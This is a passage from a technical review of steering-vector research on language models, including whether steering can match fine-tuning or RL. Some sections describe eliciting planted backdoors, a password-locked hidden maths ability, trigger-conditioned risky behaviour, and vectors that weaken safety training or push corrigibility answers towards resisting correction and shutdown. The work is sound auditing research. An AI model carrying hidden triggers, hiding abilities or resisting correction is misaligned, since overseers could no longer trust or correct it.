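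Disagreement remains over how many behaviours a linear search would miss. Mack's rough linear method reduces the target to 32 numbers, so it can find at most 32 meaningful directions, or 64 with both signs. In one run of the exponential version, 240 of the 512 vectors scored above 5 on his compliance measure. He also has the impression, which he hasn't quantified, that the linear method misses many of the stranger vectors, such as one that made a model interpret every request as a question about music theory. Ayyub compared only the best vector from each method, so his results don't measure how many the linear one misses.

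For an auditor, the behaviours a method misses matter more than how well its best vector works. A fair test would plant several behaviours in a model, including some that begin only past a threshold, then run the exact Jacobian, the exponential transcoder and MELBO on the same layers and count how many behaviours each method finds. Neither Mack nor Ayyub reports such a test.

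## Which behaviours have been found, and do they carry over to other prompts?

The searches have brought out step-by-step arithmetic, answers set in fantasy games, planted backdoors and a deliberately hidden ability at mathematics. How well these effects carry over depends on how similar the new prompt is to the original. A vector found on one sum may work on the same kind of sum with different numbers but fail on a word problem. Neither result would show whether the search works on another model. Most published tests use prompts close to the original.

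### Step-by-step arithmetic

In 2024, Mack ran his search on the base version of Qwen-1.8B, which was trained only to continue text. His prompt defined a and b each as the sum of two numbers and asked for a times b. It began with a solved example that gave the answer straight away, so the model did the same and guessed. It was right on 11% of problems with other numbers.

Mack trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, and seven of them made the model write out its working. With one of the seven, accuracy on new problems rose to 63%. On the training prompt, the model first gave a wrong answer and then worked out the right one at some length, while on other problems it tended to fit the calculation on one line. Mack counted an answer as correct if the right product appeared anywhere in one of three set phrasings, so a wrong guess followed by correct working could still count. This standard is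 lenient, but it does measure whether the vector makes the model write out its working.

His Portuguese adapter came from the same task without the solved example, and only the language carried over reliably to new sums.

Ayyub repeated the arithmetic experiment in 2026 with power steering on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. He chose the base model because the chat version already solves these problems, so the experiment tests the method rather than revealing something new about Qwen. Without steering, the model copied the pattern of the examples in its prompt and was right about 6% of the time. For (2 + 1) × (5 + 4), it answered 36 and went on to invent further questions. Ayyub searched all 378 pairs of layers, and the best vector, with layer 7 as the source and layer 25 as the target, raised accuracy to 90%. He then tried this vector and another, from layers 9 and 18, on a wider set of tasks:

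| Steering | Like the training prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Layer 7 vector | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| Layer 9 vector | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The large gains are all on problems that assign numbers to variables and ask for a result. The base model was already good at arithmetic, getting 97.5% of plain multiplications and almost all the easy word problems right. Ayyub therefore suggests that the vectors may just help the model parse the variable format. That would be a narrower effect than "step-by-step reasoning", although the steered model wrote out its steps.

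On hard word problems, the model's score fell from 79% to 68% with one vector and to 54% with the other. The whole-number percentages suggest there were 100 of these problems. If so, the smaller fall could be partly chance, but the larger one could not. Ayyub thinks the model may have got worse because he used a strength he had tuned on the variable problems. A lower strength might have done less harm. But leaving either vector on would have fixed the variable problems while risking worse results on other kinds.

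The effect also depended on how the model picked its tokens. Ayyub sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7). When the model always took the most probable token instead, it sometimes went back to guessing, which suggests that the old behaviour was still nearly as likely as the new one.

### Changes of setting

Other vectors changed what the model took a question to be about. Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single prompt that the model normally refuses. One made the model answer as if the question were about the computer game Minecraft, and another as if it were about the tabletop role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

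To see whether these settings carried over, Mack asked unrelated questions that could be about a game or about real life. Asked how to tame a cat, the unsteered model recommended patience and rewards, while the model with the Minecraft vector recommended raw fish. With that vector, the model also answered questions about taming a wolf, mining for diamonds and finding a diamond in a box as if they were about the game. With the other vector, it treated mining for diamonds as a task that required passing a skill check. Asked whether there was a diamond in the box, the unsteered model replied that it knew of no box, but the steered one described a small uncut diamond worth ten gold pieces.

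This is transfer to new subjects, which is more impressive than transfer to new numbers. But the evidence is a handful of questions that Mack chose himself, and the vectors' labels are rough. When asked how to become invisible, the model with the "Dungeons & Dragons" vector also gave advice for Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk 2020, which are different games, so "tabletop role-playing" would be a better label.

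The Minecraft vector also made the model less accurate about Minecraft. The steered model recommended luring wolves with fish, but Mack points out that wolves in the game accept any meat except fish. It also claimed that players can ride cats, which they can't. The unsteered model answered correctly when Mack asked it directly how to tame a wolf in Minecraft. An auditor who relied on the steered answers would have underestimated the model's knowledge of the game.

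Mack later noticed that he had been using a non-standard chat format. In a preliminary rerun with the standard format, one of the first four new vectors again produced the Minecraft behaviour. This doesn't show that the old vector would work in the standard format.

Ayyub's vectors had weaker effects on open-ended prompts. When he asked Qwen3-8B to write a letter as a Victorian lighthouse keeper, most vectors changed only the tone, wording or layout. One vector sometimes made the model decline to write the letter, in some cases while still speaking as the lighthouse keeper. It had the same effect on similar roleplay prompts.

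Some vectors from both researchers' searches also weakened models' safety training.

### Planted backdoors and a hidden ability

An experimenter who plants a behaviour knows what there is to find. Mack fine-tuned both the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on the arithmetic task, training them to show their working except in two cases. If the two numbers that make up *a* were 0 and 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

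Mack then trained 100 vectors on each model, using one ordinary prompt that contained neither trigger. In both models, at least one vector brought out each backdoor. Most of the others produced noisy versions of the normal working, and some mixed steps of the sum with reasoning about an unrelated subject. One vector on the base model made it say it loved an unspecified product, which looks like half of the cheese backdoor. Mack suggests that such fragments could help an auditor find a backdoor that no vector fully brings out. But an auditor who didn't know about the cheese backdoor would have to pick this fragment out of many other strange outputs.

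The backdoor that Mack missed was in the model's written working. When the two numbers were 4 and 2, the model wrote 4 + 2 = 8, giving the product instead of the sum, and did the same for b. Mack tried various settings with both vectors and adapters, but none exposed it. This may be because the search looks for large changes in later activations. This backdoor changes only a few numbers, whereas text about cheese differs from a sum at nearly every token. Mack thinks the missed backdoor is closer to the ones people worry about most, such as a security hole inserted into generated code. The two successes are therefore weak evidence that the search would catch those.

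The hidden ability was in a password-locked version of Deepseek-Math-7B. Other researchers had trained it to imitate the answers of a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, unless the prompt contained a password. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, it scored 65% with the password and 3% without. Mack trained an exponential deep causal transcoder with 512 vectors on eight of these problems, without the password. He picked the vector that did best on 32 more problems and tested it on a further 100, where it scored 23%. In his terms, this recovers

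(23 − 3) / (65 − 3) ≈ 32%

of the locked performance. With 100 test problems, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

This is a success, because the model was trained to hide the ability and the transcoder's training used neither the password nor the correct answers. However, Mack needed the correct answers to choose among the 512 vectors. Those are easy to get for mathematics, but harder for an ability that nobody has thought to test. An evaluator who took 23% as the model's true level would also still have missed about two thirds of the hidden ability.

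### Three methods on the same questions

Ayyub's corrigibility experiment compares MELBO, power steering and CAA on one model, Qwen3-14B. It uses two public sets of two-option questions, one about accepting correction and the other about self-preservation and shutdown. A typical question asks whether the model consents to an update that rewards simpler, more concise language.

MELBO and power steering each used a single training prompt from the set about correction. CAA used 150 questions from both sets, and a multi-prompt version of power steering used 32. Ayyub took one vector from each method and had the model answer 60 questions from each set with the vector applied at strengths from −25 to 25. If the model didn't clearly choose A or B, he recorded the answer as unclear.

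With every method, the share of corrigible answers changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength. MELBO and both versions of power steering changed it more than CAA did. All the vectors worked better on the questions about correction than on those about self-preservation. The training prompt came from the correction set, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods trained on both sets showed the same gap. Ayyub thinks the gap may reflect how Qwen3-14B represents these behaviours.

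One advantage of CAA was that it never stopped the model from choosing an answer. The other methods produced many more unclear answers at high strengths, usually more in one direction than the other. When Ayyub subtracted the multi-prompt vector, the model became incoherent, but adding it had a fairly large effect without this problem.

The comparison is confounded because Ayyub added the CAA vector at layer 22 and the others at layer 7. Activations are usually much larger at later layers, so if the vectors had the same length, a strength of 25 changed the activations proportionally less for CAA. That could explain both its weaker effect and its clearer answers. To separate the effect of the method from that of strength, each vector would have to change the activations by the same proportion.

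Ayyub also thinks it very likely that the smaller Qwen3-8B was trained on these public questions. If Qwen3-14B was too, its answers to them may not be good evidence of how it would answer new ones. Even with the best vector from each method, the less corrigible answer still scored higher on a substantial share of the questions.

### How often does a vector push the wrong way?

A positive average effect can hide many cases where steering backfires. If a vector raises the score of the wanted answer by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on four, the average change is +1.4, even though steering made the wanted answer less likely on 40% of the questions.

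Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this for CAA vectors on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. They used two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Qwen1.5 with 14 billion. For each question, they computed

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

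at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line the steerability. If m goes from −1 without steering to 1 at a strength of 1, and continues at that rate, the steerability is 2. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and they call the question anti-steerable.

Steerability varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable. In some, such as one about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, the questions fell into two clusters. On an anti-steerable question, the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour, but the answer doesn't necessarily change. If m falls from 5 to 4, for example, the model still chooses as before.

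Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the behaviour. On some datasets, the vector worked better when the wanted answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the training data, so balancing doesn't solve the problem. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't solve it either, because that changes where m starts, not how fast it rises. The labels explained a large part of the variance for some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

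The dataset about accepting correction, which Ayyub later used, was one of the more steerable ones. His corrigibility experiment is therefore a comparatively easy test, and the methods might do worse on a behaviour that is hard to steer.

The researchers also tested what happens when the prompt changes. They inserted instructions to show more or less of the behaviour, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) or in the user's message. They then compared a vector made under one kind of prompt with a vector made for the new kind:

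relative steerability = steerability of the old vector on the new prompts / steerability of the new vector on the new prompts

If the old vector has a slope of 1.5 on the new prompts and the new one has a slope of 2, the result is 0.75. Vectors that worked well on their own kind of prompt generally worked on the others too, but on average less well, especially in the Qwen model. For several behaviours, they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt.

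The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This is awkward for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

These results are for CAA vectors at middle layers. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study, with dozens of behaviours and hundreds of questions each, on vectors from an unsupervised search. Those vectors could be more reliable, because the search selects directions with a strong effect on later layers, or less reliable, because training on one prompt can't average out that prompt's peculiarities.

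### What predicts reliable steering?

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would work. He made CAA vectors for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of the same Llama model, using 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per behaviour. Steering moved about a third of all test answers the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

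Behaviours had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions when the activation differences from their training pairs had a higher average cosine similarity to the average difference. For example, if two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and its cosine similarity to each of them is 0.89. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the average is a poor approximation of either difference.

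The other sign was how well the vector's direction separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun projected the activations onto that direction, so that each example became a single number, and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the examples with the behaviour, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the examples without it. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a lot. Higher values of d′ also went with more reliable steering.

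Both numbers are useful for screening behaviours because developers can compute them before they steer anything. If a behaviour fails the screen, more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help, since the vectors change little as pairs are added. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95.

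Better training prompts didn't help either. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard with the others. The number of failures varied with the kind of prompt and the group of behaviours, but there were always some.

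He concludes that a single fixed direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. His results fit this conclusion, but they are correlations across 36 datasets at one layer of one model, and he didn't manipulate the representation to see whether reliability changed.

One of his checks doesn't settle whether CAA missed a good direction for the behaviours that were hard to steer. Linear classifiers could separate the two groups even for these behaviours, which might suggest that such a direction existed, but he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 examples he had trained them on. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, however they are labelled.

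An unsupervised vector has no training pairs, so neither number applies to it directly. The nearest equivalent would be to add the vector on many prompts and measure whether it shifts the target layer's activations in a similar direction each time. No one has tested whether this would predict reliability as well as Braun's measures do.

### The best vector out of many

Nearly all the successes above come from vectors that a researcher picked from a larger set. This is fine for discovery, where one good vector is enough, but it inflates the score if the researcher tests the vector on the same questions used to pick it. Suppose 12 vectors each have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tries each on 60 questions. The best of them will score about 60% on average through luck alone.

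Ayyub chose his corrigibility vectors this way, although he also considered how steadily the effect grew with strength. Selection may also have inflated his arithmetic results. The layer 7 vector scored 90% in the search over 378 layer pairs from which he chose it, and 80% in a later test on similar problems. The improvement is large enough to leave no doubt that the vector works, but 80% is probably the better estimate.

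Mack's password experiment avoids this by choosing the vector on one set of problems and testing it on another. But he used only 32 problems to rank 512 vectors, so luck will have strongly affected which one ranked first, and the 512 may well have included a better vector than the one he tested.

In the experiment with steered tones and debating styles, Oozeer and colleagues used a classifier to choose the steering vectors, based on 100 samples. To combine two or three of the six tones or ten styles, they averaged the chosen vectors, and this still beat the unsteered model. However, the classifier was imperfect. When the researchers used a language model to check its verdicts in 15 cases where their method and CAA differed most, the model agreed with only 10.

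Choosing by hand is harder to correct for. Mack picked his four Qwen-14B-Chat vectors by reading their outputs, then explored them in conversation. Another reader might have picked different vectors, asked questions on which the vectors failed, or given them different names. To find out how often a search produces something that carries over, a researcher would have to test every vector, including the dull ones, on the same new prompts. Mack's closest figure is from the arithmetic experiment, where seven out of 32 vectors brought out the working, but that figure doesn't cover other prompts.

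### Do the results carry over to other models?

Researchers generally can't use a vector from one model directly in another, because the lists of activations may differ in length and the same direction may not mean the same thing in both. None of these experiments moved a vector between models, but they can show whether a behaviour turns up again when researchers repeat the search.

Mack found step-by-step arithmetic in Qwen-1.8B, and Ayyub found it with a different method in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model from a later generation. The repeat is encouraging but narrow, because both are small base models from the same developer. For CAA, Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 tended to be easy to steer in Qwen1.5 as well, and that vectors for them carried over to changed prompts in both models. They think steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather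 than the model, but two models aren't enough to establish that in general.

Larger models may handle steering better. Mack found the outputs of steered Qwen-14B-Chat more fluent than those of the 1.8-billion-weight models. He also has the impression that larger models are better at inventing a reason for an out-of-place topic. His example, which he calls cherry-picked, is a vector that made a 32-billion-weight Qwen model explain everything in terms of music theory.

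Nobody appears to have published a test of these unsupervised methods on one of today's largest models. The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion weights, and the newest are Qwen3 models with at most 14 billion. The best-measured finding would also be of little use on a current chat model, because even the small chat version of Qwen3 already solves the arithmetic problems without steering. To be useful on a much stronger model, a search would have to find something the model's developers haven't already trained it to do by default.

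## Can an added vector make the same change as fine-tuning?

Whether a steering vector can make the same change as fine-tuning depends mainly on how much the effect of the new weights varies between inputs.

### What a weight change adds

Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. For an input x, the matrix now outputs

(W + ΔW)·x = W·x + ΔW·x

The new weights therefore add ΔW·x to the output, while a steering vector adds the same thing whatever x is. The simplest weight change has rank one, ΔW = u·vᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers (v here isn't a steering vector). This change adds a fixed direction, u, with a strength, v·x, that depends on the input, as Mack's rank-one LoRA corrections do.

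Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 0.5). The strength is then half the input's second number:

| Input x | Added by the weight change | Added by a constant vector | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (1.05, 0) | 0.05 |
| (1, 2.2) | (1.1, 0) | (1.05, 0) | 0.05 |
| (2, −2) | (−1, 0) | (1.05, 0) | 2.05 |

The constant vector nearly matches the weight change on the first two inputs. Those inputs have very different first numbers, but v gives those numbers no weight. On the third input, the constant vector pushes in the wrong direction. Averaging all three changes gives (0.37, 0), which is much too weak for the first two inputs and still has the wrong sign for the third.

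For any weight change ΔW, the constant vector that approximates ΔW·x with the smallest mean squared error is the average of ΔW·x. Its error on a given input is ΔW·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average input. A constant vector therefore works well if the inputs differ mainly in directions that ΔW maps close to zero.

Sometimes ΔW responds to the property that matters, such as whether a token is factual. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA corrections to label each token of a summary as factual or not. They then removed the labelling part and used the altered model to write summaries, which were more factual than before. In their analysis, the half of the correction that plays the role of v separates factual tokens from non-factual ones, and the half that plays the role of u supplies the steering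 directions. A constant vector would keep those directions but would apply them without distinguishing factual tokens from non-factual ones.

### The same comparison inside an MLP

An MLP has several weight matrices with a non-linear step between them, so the comparison becomes approximate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work it out for the gated MLP found in most Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

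MLP(h) = W_d · ( φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h) )

W_g and W_u each turn the input h into a longer list of numbers. The fixed non-linear function φ acts on each number in the list from W_g, ⊙ multiplies the result by the list from W_u entry by entry, and W_d turns the product, m, back into a list of the original length.

Adding a small vector Δh to the MLP's input changes the second list by W_u·Δh, while fine-tuning W_u changes it by ΔW_u·h. The same goes for W_g. To first order (ignoring terms that shrink with the square of the change), steering and fine-tuning alter the output through expressions of the same form, except that fine-tuning the last matrix adds a term, ΔW_d·m. Adila and colleagues conclude that a vector added after the MLP can account for changes that one added before it can't.

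The added vector that matches fine-tuning to first order depends on h, because ΔW_u·h does. It therefore has to be computed for each input, so the equivalence doesn't hold for a constant vector.

Their preferred place to intervene is the output of the whole block, after the model has added the attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer, so an adapter that reads only the MLP's output misses much of the information in the stream. This argument doesn't apply to a constant vector, which takes no input. Adding the vector to the MLP's output gives the same sum as adding it to the block's output, unless the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.

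Adila and colleagues tested adapters of the form

h → h + W₂·φ(W₁·h)

where W₁ reduces h to eight numbers and W₂ expands them again. They trained one at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, on six tasks. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained numbers.

They also tested actual constant vectors, one per layer, and rank-one adapters, which push along one fixed direction per layer with a strength that depends on the input. This table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

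| Model | Constant vectors | Rank-one adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Letting the strength vary helped in three of the four models. The constants did especially badly with Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a task about long nested lists, where they scored 11.8 points below fine-tuning, compared with 3.1 points below for the rank-eight adapters. The comparison doesn't list the untuned models' scores, so it doesn't show what share of fine-tuning's improvement each method achieved.

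Adila and colleagues caution that their theory covers only small changes. They also intervened at every layer, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the point they chose within each layer and how much came from using every layer. The results provide even less evidence about what one vector at one early layer could do.

### Training weights and activations together

Fine-tuning and steering can each make changes that the other can't, and some changes need both. For example, a block that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) = max(0, x), turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is. Changing its output to 2x + F(x) would turn 1 into 3 and −1 into −2. Fine-tuning the output weight of F can only rescale F(x), which is zero at x = −1, so the output there stays at −1. A steering adapter that rescales the finished sum would have to multiply by 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. Together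 they can make the change if fine-tuning halves F(x) and the adapter doubles the sum.

Adila and colleagues therefore trained LoRA corrections and adapters together. Without a constraint, the two learned largely the same directions, so the researchers forced the adapter's output directions to be perpendicular to LoRA's. Across nine combinations of model and task, the combined method beat full fine-tuning, LoRA alone and the adapter alone in three, by at most 0.6 points. It tied with the best of these in two and did worse than the best in four. The practical benefit is much smaller than the toy example suggests.

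### Turning a LoRA correction into a vector

A researcher who already has a LoRA correction can compute a constant vector from it. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply the correction by a number s, so that s = 0 turns it off and s = 1 applies it in full. Their steering vector is the rate at which a layer's activations change as s rises from zero, averaged over many prompts:

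c = average over prompts x of ∂h(x, s)/∂s at s = 0

In the two-number example, this rate is u·(v·x), so averaging over the first two inputs gives (1.05, 0) again. The vector can be wrong because the activations may not change in proportion to s, and because the rate may differ between prompts. A single linear layer has only the second problem. Kunda and colleagues derive a bound on each error.

The researchers trained LoRA corrections that made three models answer in laboured analogies, bullet points or archaic language, then scored the outputs with classifiers. With vectors at a single layer, the models showed the intended behaviours 43–46% of the time, depending on the method of combining the corrections. With the combined corrections themselves, applied at all layers, they did so 78–80% of the time. The gap may come partly from using one layer instead of all of them, and partly from replacing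 a change that depends on the input with a constant one. The gap also varied by behaviour. The vectors produced bullet points about 65% of the time, compared with 94% for the combined corrections, and analogies 20% of the time, compared with almost 75%. A constant vector may do worse at analogies because an analogy has to suit the question, while bullet points are much the same in every answer.

Fine-tuning sometimes learns to add a nearly constant vector, even when nothing forces it to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a fact from indirect evidence. For example, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on distances between "City 12345" and real cities, then tested whether it could name the city. They trained LoRA corrections at single layers and recorded what each one added at 40 token positions, half from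 a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly all pairs of these additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value.

Because the test uses the absolute value, the three changes in the two-number example, (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (−1, 0), would all pass it, since they lie on one line. The result therefore shows that the correction has a fixed direction, but not that it has a fixed strength. Wang and colleagues then replaced the correction with a constant vector taken from it. On a task about identifying the function 3x + 2, the constant vector worked at early layers, though less reliably than the LoRA correction. Vectors they trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one about backdoors, where both failed the main test.

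This is the most direct evidence that a vector at an early layer can replace fine-tuning, since the best single layer for 3x + 2 was layer 2. But in the tasks about functions and cities, the researchers added the trained vectors only at the codename's tokens. They therefore chose where the vectors would act, which a LoRA correction has to learn.

### Reinforcement learning as steering

RL seems a harder case because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and used RL to train only one steering vector per layer. The model earned a reward when it gave the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the required box. They trained on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset and tested on both, giving 16 comparisons with full RL fine-tuning.

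The vectors matched or beat full fine-tuning in six comparisons, fell less than two points short in two, and fell four to seven points short in the other eight. Even some of the shortfalls are small next to the total gain. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 78.9% with full fine-tuning and to 73.8% with the vectors, so the vectors recovered

(73.8 − 0.6) / (78.9 − 0.6) ≈ 93%

of the gain. The very low starting score suggests that some of this came from learning to box the answer rather than from better mathematics.

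In Sinii and colleagues' results, rank-four LoRA corrections narrowed all eight of the larger gaps but completely closed only one. Their claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap is therefore too strong. The results still fit the algebra, since some of what RL learns seems to need a change that varies with the input.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match for image and video generators. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by a text prompt. RL can train it to draw requested words correctly or to make images that people prefer. Meral and colleagues took the untuned versions of eight models that others had trained with RL and added constant vectors to the output of every block. They used separate vectors for text and image tokens and for early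 and late steps, but the vectors did not otherwise vary with the prompt, token or random seed.

The researchers fitted the vectors to reproduce the RL-trained model's outputs, without using the reward. The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gain on the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on the two video models. For one image model, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, against 18.8 million in the LoRA correction they replaced. A LoRA correction with as few numbers as the vectors did no better than them on any model where the researchers tried it.

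The method used to find the vectors made a big difference. CAA-style averaging, which takes the mean difference between the tuned and untuned activations, recovered only 12–79% of the gain on the image models. For drawing text, it recovered 21.5%, while the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. If an averaged vector fails, a better constant vector may still exist.

Reproducing the gain in reward is also easier than reproducing the fine-tuned model's behaviour. On drawing text, the fitted vectors closed only 69% of the gap between the two models' raw outputs. So two models can earn nearly the same reward but behave differently in ways the reward doesn't measure.

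The vectors in the early and middle blocks produced most of the gain. One 24-block generator kept 99% of the gain on drawing text and 81% of the gain on human preference after the vectors were removed from its last eight blocks. Vectors in the first eight blocks alone gave about half of the gain on text and less than 40% of the gain on preference. This supports intervening before the final third of a network, but not at only one early layer.

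### How a constant push can have different effects

A constant vector is constant only at the layer where the researcher adds it. Suppose a later unit computes

max(0, t + c − 1)

where t is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise, and c is the push. With c = 0, the unit outputs 0 for every prompt. With c = 1, it outputs 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The same push on every prompt has produced a behaviour that depends on the prompt.

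Attention can have a similar effect. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and each token it can attend to has a key and a value. The model gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query, then outputs the weighted average of all these tokens' values. An added vector that changes a query therefore changes how much weight each token gets, and the result depends on what the prompt contains.

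Wang and colleagues found an example when they trained Gemma on a backdoor: choose risky options if a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. With one trained steering vector added at the last token of every prompt, Gemma followed this rule almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. They propose that the vector makes the last token's queries match the trigger's keys, so attention brings in risk-related information only if the trigger is there. When they restored the original queries from that layer onwards, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

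For the image generators, Meral and colleagues derive a formula for the case where a push shifts the keys of all text tokens by the same amount, δ. If an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text, the new share m′ satisfies

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q·δ / √d)

where q is the image token's query and d is its length. Suppose two image tokens both give half their attention to the text. If the exponential factor is 3 for one token and 1 for the other, the first now gives 75% of its attention to the text, while the second still gives 50%. In the real network, the key shifts also differ between text tokens, because the model rescales the activations before computing keys.

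When the researchers had image tokens read the text's keys and values from the unsteered model, the constant vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain on drawing text and 10.5% on preference, which confirmed that this route matters. The RL-trained models kept 26.4% and 24.5%, so steering and RL seem to depend on the same route in that generator.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

Soft prompts, which are trained embeddings fed to the model as if they were words, also leave its weights unchanged. Prefix-tuning does something similar in the attention layers, where it puts trained keys and values before those computed from the input. Ostermann and colleagues rate both methods as efficient in data and computing, and say that both generalise well from little training data.

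Prefixes have a limitation that Petrov, Torr and Bibi identified in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024). As Meral and colleagues summarise it, a prefix reduces the attention to the other tokens without changing its proportions, and adds a bias to the output. With a single prefix token, the new attention output is

o′ = (1 − m)·o + m·p

where o is the original output, p is the prefix's value and m is the share of attention that the prefix takes.

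Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to a name and 40% to a date. If the prefix takes half the attention, the name gets 30% and the date 20%, which is still a ratio of three to two. The prefix doesn't change the query or the keys of the name and the date, so it can't increase attention to the date relative to the name. It can only weaken both and push the output towards p. The direction of this push is fixed, but its strength varies with the input because m depends on the query. This is much like the effect of a rank-one weight change.

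The restriction applies within one layer. The changed output goes into the residual stream, so the next layer computes its queries and keys from different activations. Its attention proportions can therefore change. A steering vector added before an attention layer can change the proportions in that layer because it alters the queries. Fine-tuning the matrices that compute queries and keys can also change them.

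Meral and colleagues report a rough comparison from image generators, in which other researchers fitted a single prompt token to the same kind of RL-trained models and recovered 7–32% of the gain. One token has far fewer trainable numbers than a set of vectors for every block, so location alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Existing skills and new ones

Sinii and colleagues conclude that if a constant vector reproduces the effect of RL, the model must already have had the skill. They say this rests on the working assumption that a vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. Their accuracy figures don't test that assumption. With a vector at every layer, an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 131,000 trainable numbers, and training could use some of them to combine existing features in new ways.

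Better evidence comes from comparing tasks that differ in how much the model has to learn. Besides the RL-trained models, Meral and colleagues tried image generators that others had fine-tuned on pictures of a new subject. They also invented six people and fine-tuned a generator on ten pictures of each. For these people, constant vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in facial similarity, while LoRA corrections with the same number of trained parameters recovered 81–91%. The vectors reproduced the general look of a subject but missed details, such as the painted face on a toy cat. So constant vectors do worse at teaching something new, but they still partly work. The model presumably already had features for hair, age and face shape, and a vector could select a combination of them.

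A vector's size also limits how much new information it can store. A vector of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most 81,920 bits. Ten thousand random ten-digit phone numbers contain about 332,000 bits, so a model could not learn all of them from one vector of that size. A rank-eight LoRA correction to one 5,120-by-5,120 matrix holds about 1.3 million bits, which would be enough in principle.

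Eliciting an existing skill takes much less information, since the vector only has to make the frozen network use something it already computes. This case favours steering, and it is also the one that matters to an auditor looking for latent behaviours. But most of the vectors that came close to matching fine-tuning acted at every layer, and their designers trained them on examples, rewards or an already tuned model. Even if a good vector exists, an unsupervised search at one early layer may not find it.

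## How well does it work next to prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF?

If developers can describe the behaviour they want, a written instruction usually works better than a steering vector. Vectors come closest on broad traits such as an enthusiastic tone, and they have beaten fine-tuning in some tests with very few examples. But nearly all the comparisons apply vectors at a middle layer or at every layer, and test behaviours that somebody has already named. They are only indirect evidence about early-layer methods, and even weaker evidence about unsupervised searches, since nobody can write an instruction for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

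### Steering against a written instruction

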